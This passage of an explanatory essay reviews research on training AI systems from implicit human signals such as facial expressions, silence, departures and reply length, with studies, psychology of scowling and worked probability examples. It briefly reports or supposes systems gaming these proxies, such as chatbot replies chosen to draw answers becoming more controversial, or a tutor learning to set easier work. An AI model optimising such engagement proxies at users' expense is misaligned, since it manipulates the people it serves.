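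The demonstration with a real face is much weaker evidence. The classifier got the sign of the feedback wrong about 15% of the time, and the car still learned the maze. But Arakawa and colleagues give no figures for a car trained without the face. Since the algorithm can also learn from the task's reward, it is hard to say how much the face contributed.

A robot tutor used a similar method outside the laboratory. According to Li and colleagues, Goren Gordon and colleagues combined a child's apparent mood and engagement into a reward, using fixed weights, and tested the robot for two months with 34 children in preschool classrooms. The robot learned to personalise how it motivated each child. But it was choosing among ways to encourage a child, so it didn't have to learn a task from the children's faces.

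An agent can also learn for itself what facial expressions mean. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) based their task on prosthetic arms, which have to choose a suitable grip for each object. In their on-screen version, the agent picked a grip and moved towards the object. If the user disliked the choice, they pressed a button, which deducted five points and sent the agent back to choose again. A webcam tracked 23 landmarks around the user's eyebrows and mouth. The agent learned which expressions tended to come before a press, so it could switch grips before the user had to intervene.

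In the hardest version, where every object was new, the user pressed the button an average of 137 times over 15 objects for the agent that watched the face, and 624 times for the one that didn't. In the easiest version, with only two grips, the agent that didn't watch the face did better, because a few presses were enough to teach it the right choices.

The gap in the hard version is less impressive than it looks. The agent without the camera identified each object only by a label, so nothing it learned about one object could help it with the next. The agent with the camera received no information about the object or the grip. It learned to cycle through the grips until the user's face showed approval, which works for any object but only while somebody is watching. Veeriah and colleagues also relied on a single well-trained user, whom they asked to be as expressive as possible. The user didn't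 know which agent was running, which at least rules out deliberate favouritism.

Li and colleagues tested whether facial expressions could replace button presses when members of the public train an agent. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario, and the researchers kept the data from 498. Only keypresses trained the agent, because reading faces live in a busy museum was too difficult. A camera recorded the visitors' faces, and the researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also help train the agent. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that ranked them against the family or friends training agents alongside them.

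The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from a two-second clip of someone's face whether that person had just pressed the positive or the negative key. They tested it on people whose faces were not in the training data.

| What the visitors experienced | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No mention of faces, no leaderboard | 66% |
| Told that their faces would train the agent | 70% |
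| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing at random gives about 50%. The first row is the closest to ordinary use, and even those visitors knew they were training an agent.

To test whether an agent could learn from the network's predictions, Li and colleagues substituted them for the keypresses in the recordings. For the first three groups, the resulting agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. For the fourth group, they scored around 10 points, against around 20 for agents trained on the true sign of every keypress. Both scores are low in a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level. One reason is that many trainers moved on to teaching Mario tricks that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, so the score is a poor measure of what the trainers wanted.

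The simulation also made the problem easier by using keypresses to locate each reaction. Each clip ran from one second before a keypress to one second after it. Without the keypresses, the system would also have to detect when the person was reacting.

### Watching people who have not been asked to teach

Most people in these experiments knew they were training something, but Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who didn't. Their method, EMPATHIC, has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent whose successes and failures the researchers can already score, and a network learns to predict the score from the viewers' faces. In the second, the network reads faces while an agent works on a task for which the network has no score.

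The first stage needs watchers who care about the outcome, so Cui and colleagues tied their pay to the performance of the bus they watched. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a yellow bus move around a small grid. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Each watcher started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a bus for each of three sessions, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end. They also chose which vehicle to lease, which affected only its appearance but might make them more invested. The researchers told the watchers that their reactions were being recorded for research, but gave no further detail about how the reactions would be used.

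The bus was designed to perform poorly. At the start of a session and after every pickup or collision, it chose at random whether to head for a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car. It also had a 10% chance at each step of choosing again, which was intended to provoke more reactions through sudden changes of course.

Six of the researchers first tried to read the faces. They watched a recording of each person beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three objects from best to worst. The measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesswork. The best of the six averaged 0.57, which means they put a pair of objects in the right order about 78% of the time, so the faces clearly contained some information. But most of the six did badly. The average across all six was only 0.21, or about 60% of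 pairs in the right order, and one researcher did worse than chance.

### From a face to a reward

The automatic version starts with software that measures facial muscle movements and head position in each video frame. Cui and colleagues subtracted a running average of the head's position so that it didn't matter where someone sat. They also measured how quickly the position changed, which helps detect nods and head shakes. They then merged neighbouring frames to cover a longer period with less data.

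Choosing the period was harder. The researchers marked gestures by hand and found that reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. They tried many windows within that range, and the best one began at the event and covered the next twelve merged frames, so the system made each judgement after a short delay.

A neural network uses this window to estimate the probability that the event was worth −5, −1 or +6. During training it also had to predict gestures the researchers had marked by hand, which helped it learn from so little data. The network receives no information about the bus or the map, so it can learn only what people look like when something bad has happened, not that parked cars are bad. This might allow it to work on a different task.

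The agent combines these estimates into a belief about which objects are good. There are six ways to assign three rewards to three kinds of object. Let $m$ be one of these assignments, $q$ the event and $x$ the reaction. The agent updates its belief by

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\, P(m)$$

Suppose the agent starts with all six assignments equally likely, at about 17% each. The bus hits a parked car, and the network reads the watcher's face as 60% likely to mean −5, 25% likely to mean −1 and 15% likely to mean +6. Two of the six assignments give parked cars a value of −5, and each of them rises to 30%. Next the bus picks up a passenger, and the network reads the face as 60% likely to mean +6 and 20% likely to mean each of the other values. Multiplying the two readings and rescaling raises the correct assignment to 49%. The next most likely assignment, at 20%, also values passengers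 most but swaps the two penalties. The agent would already head for passengers, even though the network was far from certain about either face.

The example also shows why the method can work even when quite a few faces are misread, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction. It is less robust to a bad starting belief. Cui and colleagues tried six starting beliefs, and the agent recovered the true assignment from four of them after enough events. The hardest to overcome was a 90% belief in the assignment that swaps the two penalties, because people's single gestures looked much the same whether they had lost one dollar or five.

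### Three tests

Cui and colleagues first tested the network on sessions it hadn't seen, with the same 17 watchers. It ranked the objects significantly better than random guessing across the group ($p = 0.002$, or $p = 0.02$ without the extra training on gestures). It generally did badly on people the researchers had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people show little on their faces.

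In the second test, which was live, ten new people each watched a single session in which the bus updated its belief from their reactions and changed its behaviour as it went. The bus earned more than the average for a randomly moving bus in nine of the ten sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In seven sessions, its final belief rated the rewards that lead to the best behaviour as the most likely. Guessing would achieve this about one time in three, since two of the six assignments put passengers first. The belief had settled firmly on those two assignments in only three sessions.

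These ten people were friends of the researchers, who ran the test in their own homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. The watchers had no money at stake and no practice at the game, and Cui and colleagues suspect that both made the results worse. But a bus that moves at random is easy to beat. The test shows that live reactions can steer an agent in the right direction. It doesn't show whether they do so as well as a few deliberate button presses would, because the researchers didn't compare the two.

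For the third test, 14 of the original watchers saw a robot arm sort objects on a table. The arm earned $2 for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. Each person watched seven of eight short performances. The network had learned from faces reacting to the bus game, and the researchers used only its prediction of whether a reaction was good or bad. They averaged these predictions over each performance, then over all the watchers. The resulting ranking of the eight performances agreed well with the true ranking ($\tau = 0.70$, $p = 0.03$).

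This is the most encouraging of the three results, because a robot's owner can't be expected to sit through a calibration game for every new chore. But the network had already been trained on these watchers' faces, and the figure pools all of them, whereas a household robot would usually have only one or two.

The bus game also made it easier to tell which facial reactions mattered than it would be for most machines. Something good or bad happened only when the bus ran into an object, so the agent could detect those moments and ignore the watcher's face the rest of the time. When Cui and colleagues tried to predict subtler things, such as whether each move was the best available, the network did no better than a constant guess. They think this was partly because consecutive moves produce nearly identical stretches of video but need different labels. The relevant moments would be much harder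 to pick out for a robot whose mistakes build up gradually, such as one washing dishes badly.

### Drawings that make people smile

People's facial expressions can also improve what a model produces, which is closer to the work of a chatbot. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things like cats and crabs. It makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers, and slightly different numbers give a slightly different drawing.

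In a pilot study, seven people looked more amused and contented when viewing drawings they rated highly, and sadder or more concentrated when viewing those they rated poorly. The researchers then recorded 28 people looking at 334 drawings, measuring each expression against that person's usual one. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the 128 numbers fed into Sketch RNN. A second learned to adjust those numbers so that the first would predict happier faces. Sketch RNN stayed the same.

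The new model's drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness among 76 viewers than the original model's drawings. The changes in contentment and concentration were in the hoped-for direction but too small to be conclusive. Jaques and colleagues also asked 79 people which of two drawings they preferred. The participants chose the new model's drawing 2,843 times (62%) and the original model's 1,770 times (38%).

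The second comparison matters more because a model trained to make people smile might have produced drawings that were funny only for being bad. Viewers would then have smiled more and still preferred the originals. Some of the smiles had little to do with quality. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, or at their own faces on the webcam, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. The new model also drew cats with larger, smiling faces, apparently because people smiled back at them.

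### Detecting errors and learning from them

These experiments all date from 2020 or earlier. A newer series of competitions, ERR@HRI, focuses on an earlier step, detecting from people's behaviour that a robot has made an error. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, which used data from 23 employees who talked to a robotic well-being coach at work. The organisers' own models were only slightly better than chance at detecting the robot's mistakes and moments when the employee felt awkward.

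Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, turned to robots and voice assistants that run on large language models. They provided nearly 16 hours of conversations with 42 people, who planned trips, discussed symptoms and debated capital punishment. Two observers marked 414 errors, such as interrupting the user or failing to answer, and noted that people did not react to every one. They separately marked 224 moments when the user visibly tried to correct the machine, usually by interrupting it. The two sets only partly overlap. A detector trained only on malfunctions would miss cases where a robot does what its designers intended but still annoys someone.

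The 2026 competition shows that the problem remains difficult with a webcam alone. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 45 people watching videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. Competitors had to tell from the viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. The organisers' baseline model had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, where guessing gives 50%. It mostly answered "failure", which was usually correct because 87% of the recordings were reactions to failures.

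In a second task, 29 people watched clips that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. Given the face of one person who predicted a good ending and one who predicted a bad ending, the baseline model would pick out the pessimist about 56% of the time. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one task, though that is a low standard. The baselines were small image networks of older types, so current models may be able to read more from a face than these scores suggest. The viewers were also watching strangers' mishaps, and people may react more visibly when a robot is wasting their own time or money.

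None of the three competitions asks entrants to train a robot on the errors they detect. Such training appears to be much rarer than detection, although the organisers don't survey it. The closest thing in their papers to a language-model agent that learns from faces is VITA, a robotic coach that Spitale and colleagues built in 2023. It adapts to how positive a person's expression is and how long they speak. But a system can adapt this way by changing what it does next in the conversation, without training the language model.

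Training is harder because errors take up so little of the recorded time. If each of the 414 errors in the 2025 recordings lasted six seconds, together they would fill about 4% of the 16 hours. A detector that caught 80% of that time and raised false alarms during 10% of the rest would be wrong nearly three times for every time it was right. If a robot treated each alarm as a punishment, most of its punishments would be for things it had done correctly.

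## Does a frown mean the system did something wrong?

People lower their eyebrows for many reasons, so a robot can detect the movement correctly and still misinterpret it. Concluding from a frown that the system did something wrong takes two inferences: that the movement shows displeasure, and that something the system did caused the displeasure. Psychologists have tested the first inference for decades, mostly with anger, the much-studied emotion closest to disapproval. They usually call a face with lowered brows a scowl and keep "frown" for a sad face, so in their terms the nurse who frowned at her cover letter was probably scowling.

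### How often do angry people scowl?

According to the theory of basic emotions, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, anger, fear, disgust and a few other emotions each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere share. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence. In a typical experiment, researchers show people something upsetting or amusing, ask what they feel, and code the movements of their facial muscles. The review cites a summary of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions.

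A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that when people felt an emotion, the complete predicted expression appeared 13% of the time, rising to 23% when partial expressions were included. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. If both measures follow bell curves, someone who guessed that the more expressive of two people felt the stronger emotion would be right about 60% of the time. For anger, Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, reports from the same meta-analysis that people scowled at least partially in about 35% of episodes.

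There is much less evidence on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, because most studies don't report it. Le Mau and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, analysed photographs of well-known actors performing detailed scenarios, such as a woman confronting the lover who rejected her. Barrett uses that study to derive a 48% false-positive rate for scowls as a sign of anger. This rate shouldn't be combined with the 35% rate of scowling during anger, because together they would make a scowl evidence against anger, which is hard to believe. Actors in dramatic scenes scowl for many reasons, and someone watching a robot fold towels probably scowls far less.

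Defenders of basic emotions read the same data differently. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, point out that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. Barrett replies that an effect of that size still leaves plenty of room for mistakes about what a particular person feels. In *Debate* (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015), an exchange with two critics of the theory, defenders Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro had already conceded that the link between feelings and facial movements is weak, with correlations usually between 0.25 and 0.40. They added that laboratories rarely provoke real fear or anger, and that the voice, the head and the rest of the body carry much of the signal.

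The two camps disagree much less about the numbers than about what they imply for a theory of emotion. A correlation of 0.30 is poor for a machine that has to judge one face, but it might be enough for a machine that can pool thousands of faces, as long as the misreadings are unrelated to what the machine did.

### Frowning at someone

The psychologists Carlos Crivelli and Alan Fridlund see facial movements as tools of social influence, not as displays of emotion. In the 2015 exchange, Fridlund argued that a smile counts as an affiliative display because it tends to promote affiliation in certain settings, whatever the smiling person feels. By the same reasoning, a scowl is a move in an interaction that may get someone to back off or stop.

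Studies of winning judo fighters support this view. Barrett and colleagues report that in the first study, only 8 of 55 winners produced the full smile, with raised cheeks, that people associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Facing an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were.

If Crivelli and Fridlund are right, a scowl exists to influence whoever sees it, which fits the idea of a frown as a sanction. The system then needs to infer what the nurse wants it to do differently rather than whether she is angry, and that is the more useful question anyway. Their view also makes it more natural to treat reactions as choices, as Jeon and colleagues do, because it holds that people use expressions to get a result, even without much thought, rather than showing them involuntarily.

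But the same view makes a frown weaker evidence of feeling. Someone who is furious may look calm because a scowl would serve no purpose. The nurse was alone with a laptop that couldn't respond to her expression, so a blank face would have revealed little about her opinion of the letter. People who discover that a machine gives way when they scowl can also scowl on purpose. The results from the museum visitors who trained Mario agents fit this view loosely, since a network read their faces slightly better when they knew their expressions would count.

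Keltner and Cordaro accept that people use expressions to signal intentions, but think the intention and the feeling usually go together. If so, a frown is usually evidence of both, and the distinction would matter mainly when someone is alone or has a reason to pretend.

### When faults are rare

Suppose a household robot makes a mistake in 2% of its actions. Its owner scowls after 30% of the mistakes and after 5% of the actions that were fine. These numbers are illustrative. The 30% is a little below the figure for anger, and is generous, because owners won't notice or mind every mistake. Assume too that the camera never misreads a movement. With $F$ for a fault and $S$ for a scowl, Bayes' rule gives

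$$P(F \mid S) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.30}{0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.11$$

In 1,000 actions, the robot makes 20 mistakes and sees a scowl after 6 of them. It also sees 49 scowls after the 980 actions that were fine. A scowl raises the probability of a mistake from 2% to 11%, but 49 of the 55 scowls follow actions that were fine. The absence of a scowl is even less informative, since it lowers the probability only from 2% to 1.5%.

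| Assumption changed | Probability of a fault after a scowl |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The owner scowls after every mistake | 29% |
| The owner scowls after 15% of fine actions | 4% |
| The owner scowls after 1% of fine actions | 38% |
| The robot makes a mistake in 20% of its actions | 60% |

Even if the owner scowled at every mistake, most scowls would still be false alarms. The chance that a scowl reflects a mistake can rise well above 29% only if the owner scowls less often for other reasons, or if there is other evidence of a mistake.

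Real systems also misread the facial movements themselves, which adds to the error. Barrett and colleagues report that automatic coding of facial movements agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, frontal faces. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%. Newer software may be more accurate, but it would still have the problem shown in the table.

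Pooling reactions from different people can strengthen a weak signal. Suppose ten people watch the robot do the same thing and three of them scowl. If their reactions are independent, each scowl multiplies the odds of a fault by 6 (30% divided by 5%), and each calm face multiplies them by about 0.74 (70% divided by 95%). The probability of a fault rises to 34%. If a hundred people watched and thirty scowled, a fault would be practically certain. A hundred readings of a single owner who squints at everything wouldn't justify that confidence, because the readings aren't independent.

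### Errors that average out and errors that don't

People sometimes frown when the system has done nothing wrong. More data corrects for these frowns only if they are equally common whatever the system does. They then raise the frown rate by the same amount for good and bad behaviour, so the difference between the two becomes clear with enough observations. If some behaviours attract more of these frowns than others, a larger dataset makes the system more confident in the wrong conclusion.

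Reactions to something else in the room mostly average out. A barking dog is as likely to interrupt a good action as a bad one, so it slows learning but doesn't bias it. Distractions that come with the task don't average out. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax bill may be scowling at the bill, and a system that compared those scowls with the faces of people asking for recipes would learn to rate its tax answers as bad. Developers can remove this bias by comparing reactions to different answers to the same kind of question and assigning those answers to users at random.

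A delayed reaction shifts some of the blame for a mistake onto neighbouring actions. This is harmless if those actions vary, because over many episodes the blame builds up on the mistake and spreads thinly over the other actions. It can be damaging if the same action always follows the mistake. Suppose a robot apologises every time it drops something, and its designers have assumed too short a delay between an action and the reaction to it. If its owner always scowls about a dropped plate during the apology, the robot would attribute the scowl to the apology, and more data would make it more confident that people dislike apologies.

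Individual differences in expressiveness average out across a large group but not within a household. If a company shows two versions of a product to thousands of randomly chosen users, each group will have about as many people who rarely change expression, though the results will still be biased towards expressive people. A home robot with one owner can't average across people, so if that owner rarely moves their face, even ten thousand recordings won't show what they disapprove of.

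Cultural differences systematically bias any system that learns in one place and is used in another. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 recordings of people reacting to videos, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, but many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions. A threshold that works well for American scowls could therefore overcount or undercount Japanese ones, and more American data wouldn't correct this.

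Facial expressions sometimes differ across cultures in meaning as well as intensity. Barrett and colleagues write that a quick eyebrow raise means a general "yes" among Samoans but is an impolite way for adults to greet each other in Japan. People on the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea read a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while Western researchers associate it with fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise found little evidence that people in a Tanzanian foraging society read faces as the theory of basic emotions predicts. Those studies concern how people interpret faces. Barrett and colleagues found no studies of the faces that people in remote small-scale societies make spontaneously during emotional events.

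Politeness is harder to deal with because it can reverse the signal. Every society has display rules, conventions about which feelings to show to whom, and children follow them early. In experiments by the psychologist Pamela Cole, which Barrett and colleagues recount, preschool children earned a wrapped present that turned out to contain something like a broken pair of sunglasses. They smiled and said thank you to the adult who gave it to them, though many looked down and slumped. Adults can also smile when a task annoys them. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which people smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one. A system that scores every smile as +1, like the robot car that Arakawa and colleagues trained, would therefore treat some of its failures as successes, and training it on more recordings would not fix this.

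People may also be less expressive with a machine than with another person. The social-influence view predicts this for machines that don't respond to faces, since scowling at them achieves nothing. If people hold back equally whatever the machine does, the signal is weaker, but more data makes up for it. A detector trained on conversations between people would still misclassify their muted faces as content. And if people are more expressive with a humanlike robot, it could draw more scowls than a plain one for the same mistakes. A developer who chose between the two designs by counting scowls would then favor the plain robot even though it performed no better.

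Concentration may be the most misleading cause of frowns, because it looks like anger and depends directly on what the system does. People scowl when they are confused or thinking hard, so a maths tutor that sets difficult problems will cause more frowning than one that sets easy problems, however well it teaches. If it trained on those faces, it would learn to set easier work, and data from more pupils would reinforce the error. But developers cannot simply tell the system to ignore concentration, because it can also be a mild sign of disapproval. In the pilot study for Sketch RNN, viewers looked more concentrated when they saw drawings they rated poorly.

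### Knowing the person and the situation

Calibration means learning what a particular person's face usually does and how it changes when something goes wrong. In the table, the probability of a fault after a scowl is 4% for an owner who scowls at 15% of fine actions and 38% for one who scowls at 1% of them. A robot that assumed both owners scowl at 5% of fine actions would estimate 11% for each. It would give far too much weight to the first owner's scowls and too little to the second's.

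Results from tennis suggest that faces and feelings match better within one person than the general averages imply. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* compared what competitive players felt and showed after each point. After lost points, the intensity of a player's negative feelings and negative expressions had a within-person correlation of 0.64. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, someone comparing a player's expressions after two lost points could pick the more upsetting point about 72% of the time, compared with 60% for a correlation of 0.30. Part of the difference may come from the setting, since a lost point is a clear event, observers know when to look, and players have little reason to hide their feelings out of politeness.

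The situation can matter more than the face when people judge emotion. Barrett describes a photograph of Serena Williams with her eyes pinched shut and her mouth wide open. Cropped to the face, it looks like terror, but Williams had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. In the study of actors, one group rated the emotion in the written scenarios, another rated the faces alone, and a third rated the faces together with their scenarios. The scenario ratings predicted the third group's answers better than the face ratings did. This shows what people infer when they have both the face and the scenario, which isn't necessarily what the person in the picture feels.

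Context also changes a robot's starting estimate of the chance of a fault. If the robot pays attention to its owner's face only after an action it already has some reason to doubt, such as a grip that slipped, that chance might start at 20% instead of 2%. The same scowl would then raise it to 60%.

The tennis players and actors weren't reacting to a machine, so these results don't measure how much calibration or context would help a robot detect its own mistakes. The 2026 ERR@HRI competition came closer to that problem, but its baseline used only the viewer's face and performed near chance. That result suggests how badly a general face-based detector can do, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge of the person would add. A direct test would compare a general detector with one fitted to each person, using the same people and the same robot errors.

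Calibration would also require owners to go back to giving explicit ratings, at least for the first few weeks. To learn that one owner's scowl means concentration and another's means annoyance, a robot needs cases where it can tell whether it made a mistake without relying on the owner's expression. Some mistakes, like dropping a plate, are obvious from the task, but the robot would have to ask about the rest.

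## What do silence, short replies and leaving reveal?

A chatbot without a camera can't detect a frown, but it can record when a person stops writing. However, people stop both when a reply is no use to them and when it gives them what they need. The nurse closed the chat window after getting a faulty cover letter, but she might have closed it just as quickly after getting a perfect one.

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a reply, and 30% of these leave at once because they have what they need. Of the dissatisfied users, 50% leave at once because they have given up. Out of 100 users, 24 leave satisfied and 10 leave dissatisfied, so about 29% of those who leave are dissatisfied. A developer who labelled every departure a failure and every other reply a success would get 34 of the 100 labels wrong, compared with 20 if they labelled every reply a success.

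Labels as poor as these can still help compare two replies. If a weaker reply satisfied 60% of users, 38% of users would leave at once instead of 34%, and a company with enough users could detect the difference. But this works only if satisfied users are equally likely to leave after either reply. A more complete answer satisfies more people and also gives them less reason to stay. It might satisfy 90% of users, yet half of the satisfied users and half of the dissatisfied ones might leave at once. A system trained to prevent departures would then learn to give the weaker reply, and more data wouldn't correct the mistake.

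### Good abandonment

Search companies have faced this problem for longer. A search that ends without a click may mean that the results were bad or that the results page already answered the question. Li, Huffman and Tokuda named the second case "good abandonment" in their 2009 paper, *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes, for example, may need only the opening hours at the top of the page. They examined abandoned queries from phones and desktop computers in three locales and found that a significant share could be good abandonment, with a higher share on phones in every locale.

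Researchers took abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction until search engines began to show answers as well as links, according to *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016). *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiselava and colleagues, 2016) reports that search companies try especially hard to satisfy phone users directly on the results page. That undermines the usual measures of satisfaction, which rely on clicks and time spent on a page.

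The problem is probably worse for chatbots, which usually give the answer itself rather than links to click. The meaning of a departure also depends on the request. Someone who leaves after asking for the boiling point of ethanol probably got the answer, but someone who leaves after one exchange about a forty-page contract probably hasn't finished. As with frowns, comparing reactions only within one type of request helps, but developers would still need other evidence of who was satisfied. They could ask a random sample of departing users, although those who answered might not be typical.

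### Silence from someone with known habits

Silence is easier to interpret if the system knows when a person tends to react. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. With a trainer who only punishes, silence means approval.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this idea into a learning method. In their model, a trainer watches an agent act and decides whether the action was right, with a probability $\epsilon$ of misjudging it. The trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after an action that seems right and with probability $\mu^-$ after one that seems wrong. The chance of silence is therefore

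$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-$$

If a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, ignores 90% of those that seem right and ignores 10% of those that seem wrong, silence follows 86% of right actions and 14% of wrong ones. An agent that gave an action a 50% chance of being right should raise its estimate to 86% when the trainer says nothing. If the trainer had the opposite habit, the agent should lower its estimate to 14%. If the trainer ignored 10% of both kinds, silence would carry no information and the estimate would stay at 50%.

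Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats that approached from different sides of the screen. The volunteers could press one key to reward the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions, they usually rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, in 6 they mainly punished, and in 3 they seldom did either. So silence more often signalled mild disapproval than approval. But the researchers had recruited partly through dog-training groups, and many dog trainers favour rewards. Most paid participants from an online work platform responded to both right and wrong actions.

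The agent can learn the trainer's habits during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown which action is right in some situations, it can count how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, then use those rates to interpret silence in other situations. An agent that did this learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for an otherwise similar agent that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed any training in that comparison. Most participants had trained dogs, so the method may help less with other people. The advantage appeared late in training, because the agent first needed enough explicit feedback to work out the trainer's habits.

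A wrong guess about a trainer's feedback habits can be worse than ignoring silence. If the agent assumes that the trainer only punishes when they only reward, it will interpret the silence after each mistake as approval. Habits can also change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which trainers gradually stop praising an action as the agent adopts it, which saves them effort. An agent that learned early to treat silence as disapproval would then start to count silence against actions it was performing correctly.

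Chatbot users may have more in common with the few trainers in the dog study who mainly punished, since people have little reason to write back when an answer is fine. If so, silence after a reply is weak evidence of approval. But the volunteers in that study knew they were training something and were watching it. A chatbot user who says nothing may not have read the reply yet, and many users have too few conversations for a system to learn their habits.

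### Short replies as labels

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested whether training on silence and short replies could improve a chatbot without any ratings. They used public records of conversations between users and BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot for casual conversation, from August 2022 to January 2023. The records held 3.1 million messages from each side.

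The researchers labelled each BlenderBot message good or bad according to what the user did next. The simplest label counted a message as good if the user replied at all. A second label required a reply of at least 5 words, and a third required at least 20. The remaining three required at least 5 words and a tone that existing software classified as non-negative for one label, positive for another and joyful for the last.

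For each label, the researchers trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation so far and BlenderBot's message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. BlenderBot itself didn't change. Five crowdworkers compared each chosen message with the one BlenderBot would normally have sent. The language model GPT-3.5 checked the messages for controversial or unfriendly content, and its answers matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

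In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new message won minus the percentage it lost.

| What counted as a good message | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19% | 9.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17% | 12.5% |
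| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing messages that would get a reply didn't make them better, and it made more of them controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that such messages may provoke the user into answering again. The result is discouraging for learning from departures, because people chatting with BlenderBot mostly had no task to finish. Their leaving should have been a clearer sign of displeasure than that of someone who wants a cover letter and may leave once they have it.

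Reply length was more useful. The 20-word label had the largest lead, and only it and the joy label had leads that were statistically significant at the 5% level. But people can also write twenty words in anger, which may be why the 20-word label produced more unfriendly messages. Requiring joy as well avoided this and halved the share of controversial messages.

Labels with a minimum length also penalise messages that get a short reply from a satisfied person. "Perfect, thank you" is three words long, so five of the six labels would count the message before it as a failure. Pang and colleagues set the minimum partly because their software was poor at judging the tone of very short replies. Current language models can probably do this better, so a developer repeating the study might be able to drop the minimum and tell grateful short replies from cold ones.

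The evidence is limited despite the 3.1 million messages. Crowdworkers compared at most 200 pairs of messages for each label, and they made the second hundred comparisons only for labels that had done well in the first hundred, which tends to overstate how well those labels work. Some of the improvement may also have come from choosing among 20 candidates. Picking the one to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a lead of 3 points without using any feedback, although a lead that small could be chance.

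The figures for controversial messages also come from samples of 200. The fall from 34 messages to 17 under the joy label is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 34 to 49 under the simplest label is less certain. Not every controversial message is bad, either. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids them may also avoid serious conversations, for example about social injustice.

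### Keeping the conversation going

Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how much more the user would write in the rest of the conversation. Their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they dropped that signal. Two other groups did train chatbots to prolong conversations.

The computer scientist Natasha Jaques, who had used people's smiles to improve a model's drawings, led one of them. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded people's conversations with them. They then trained new chatbots on the recordings, each with a different reward signal, and asked people to rate the chatbots on five seven-point scales.

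A chatbot that learned to prolong conversations scored 13.6 out of 35, and one that learned to make users write more words scored 13.7. A chatbot that learned from the sentiment of users' messages scored 15.4. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that sentiment is the better signal, but it agrees with the BlenderBot results.

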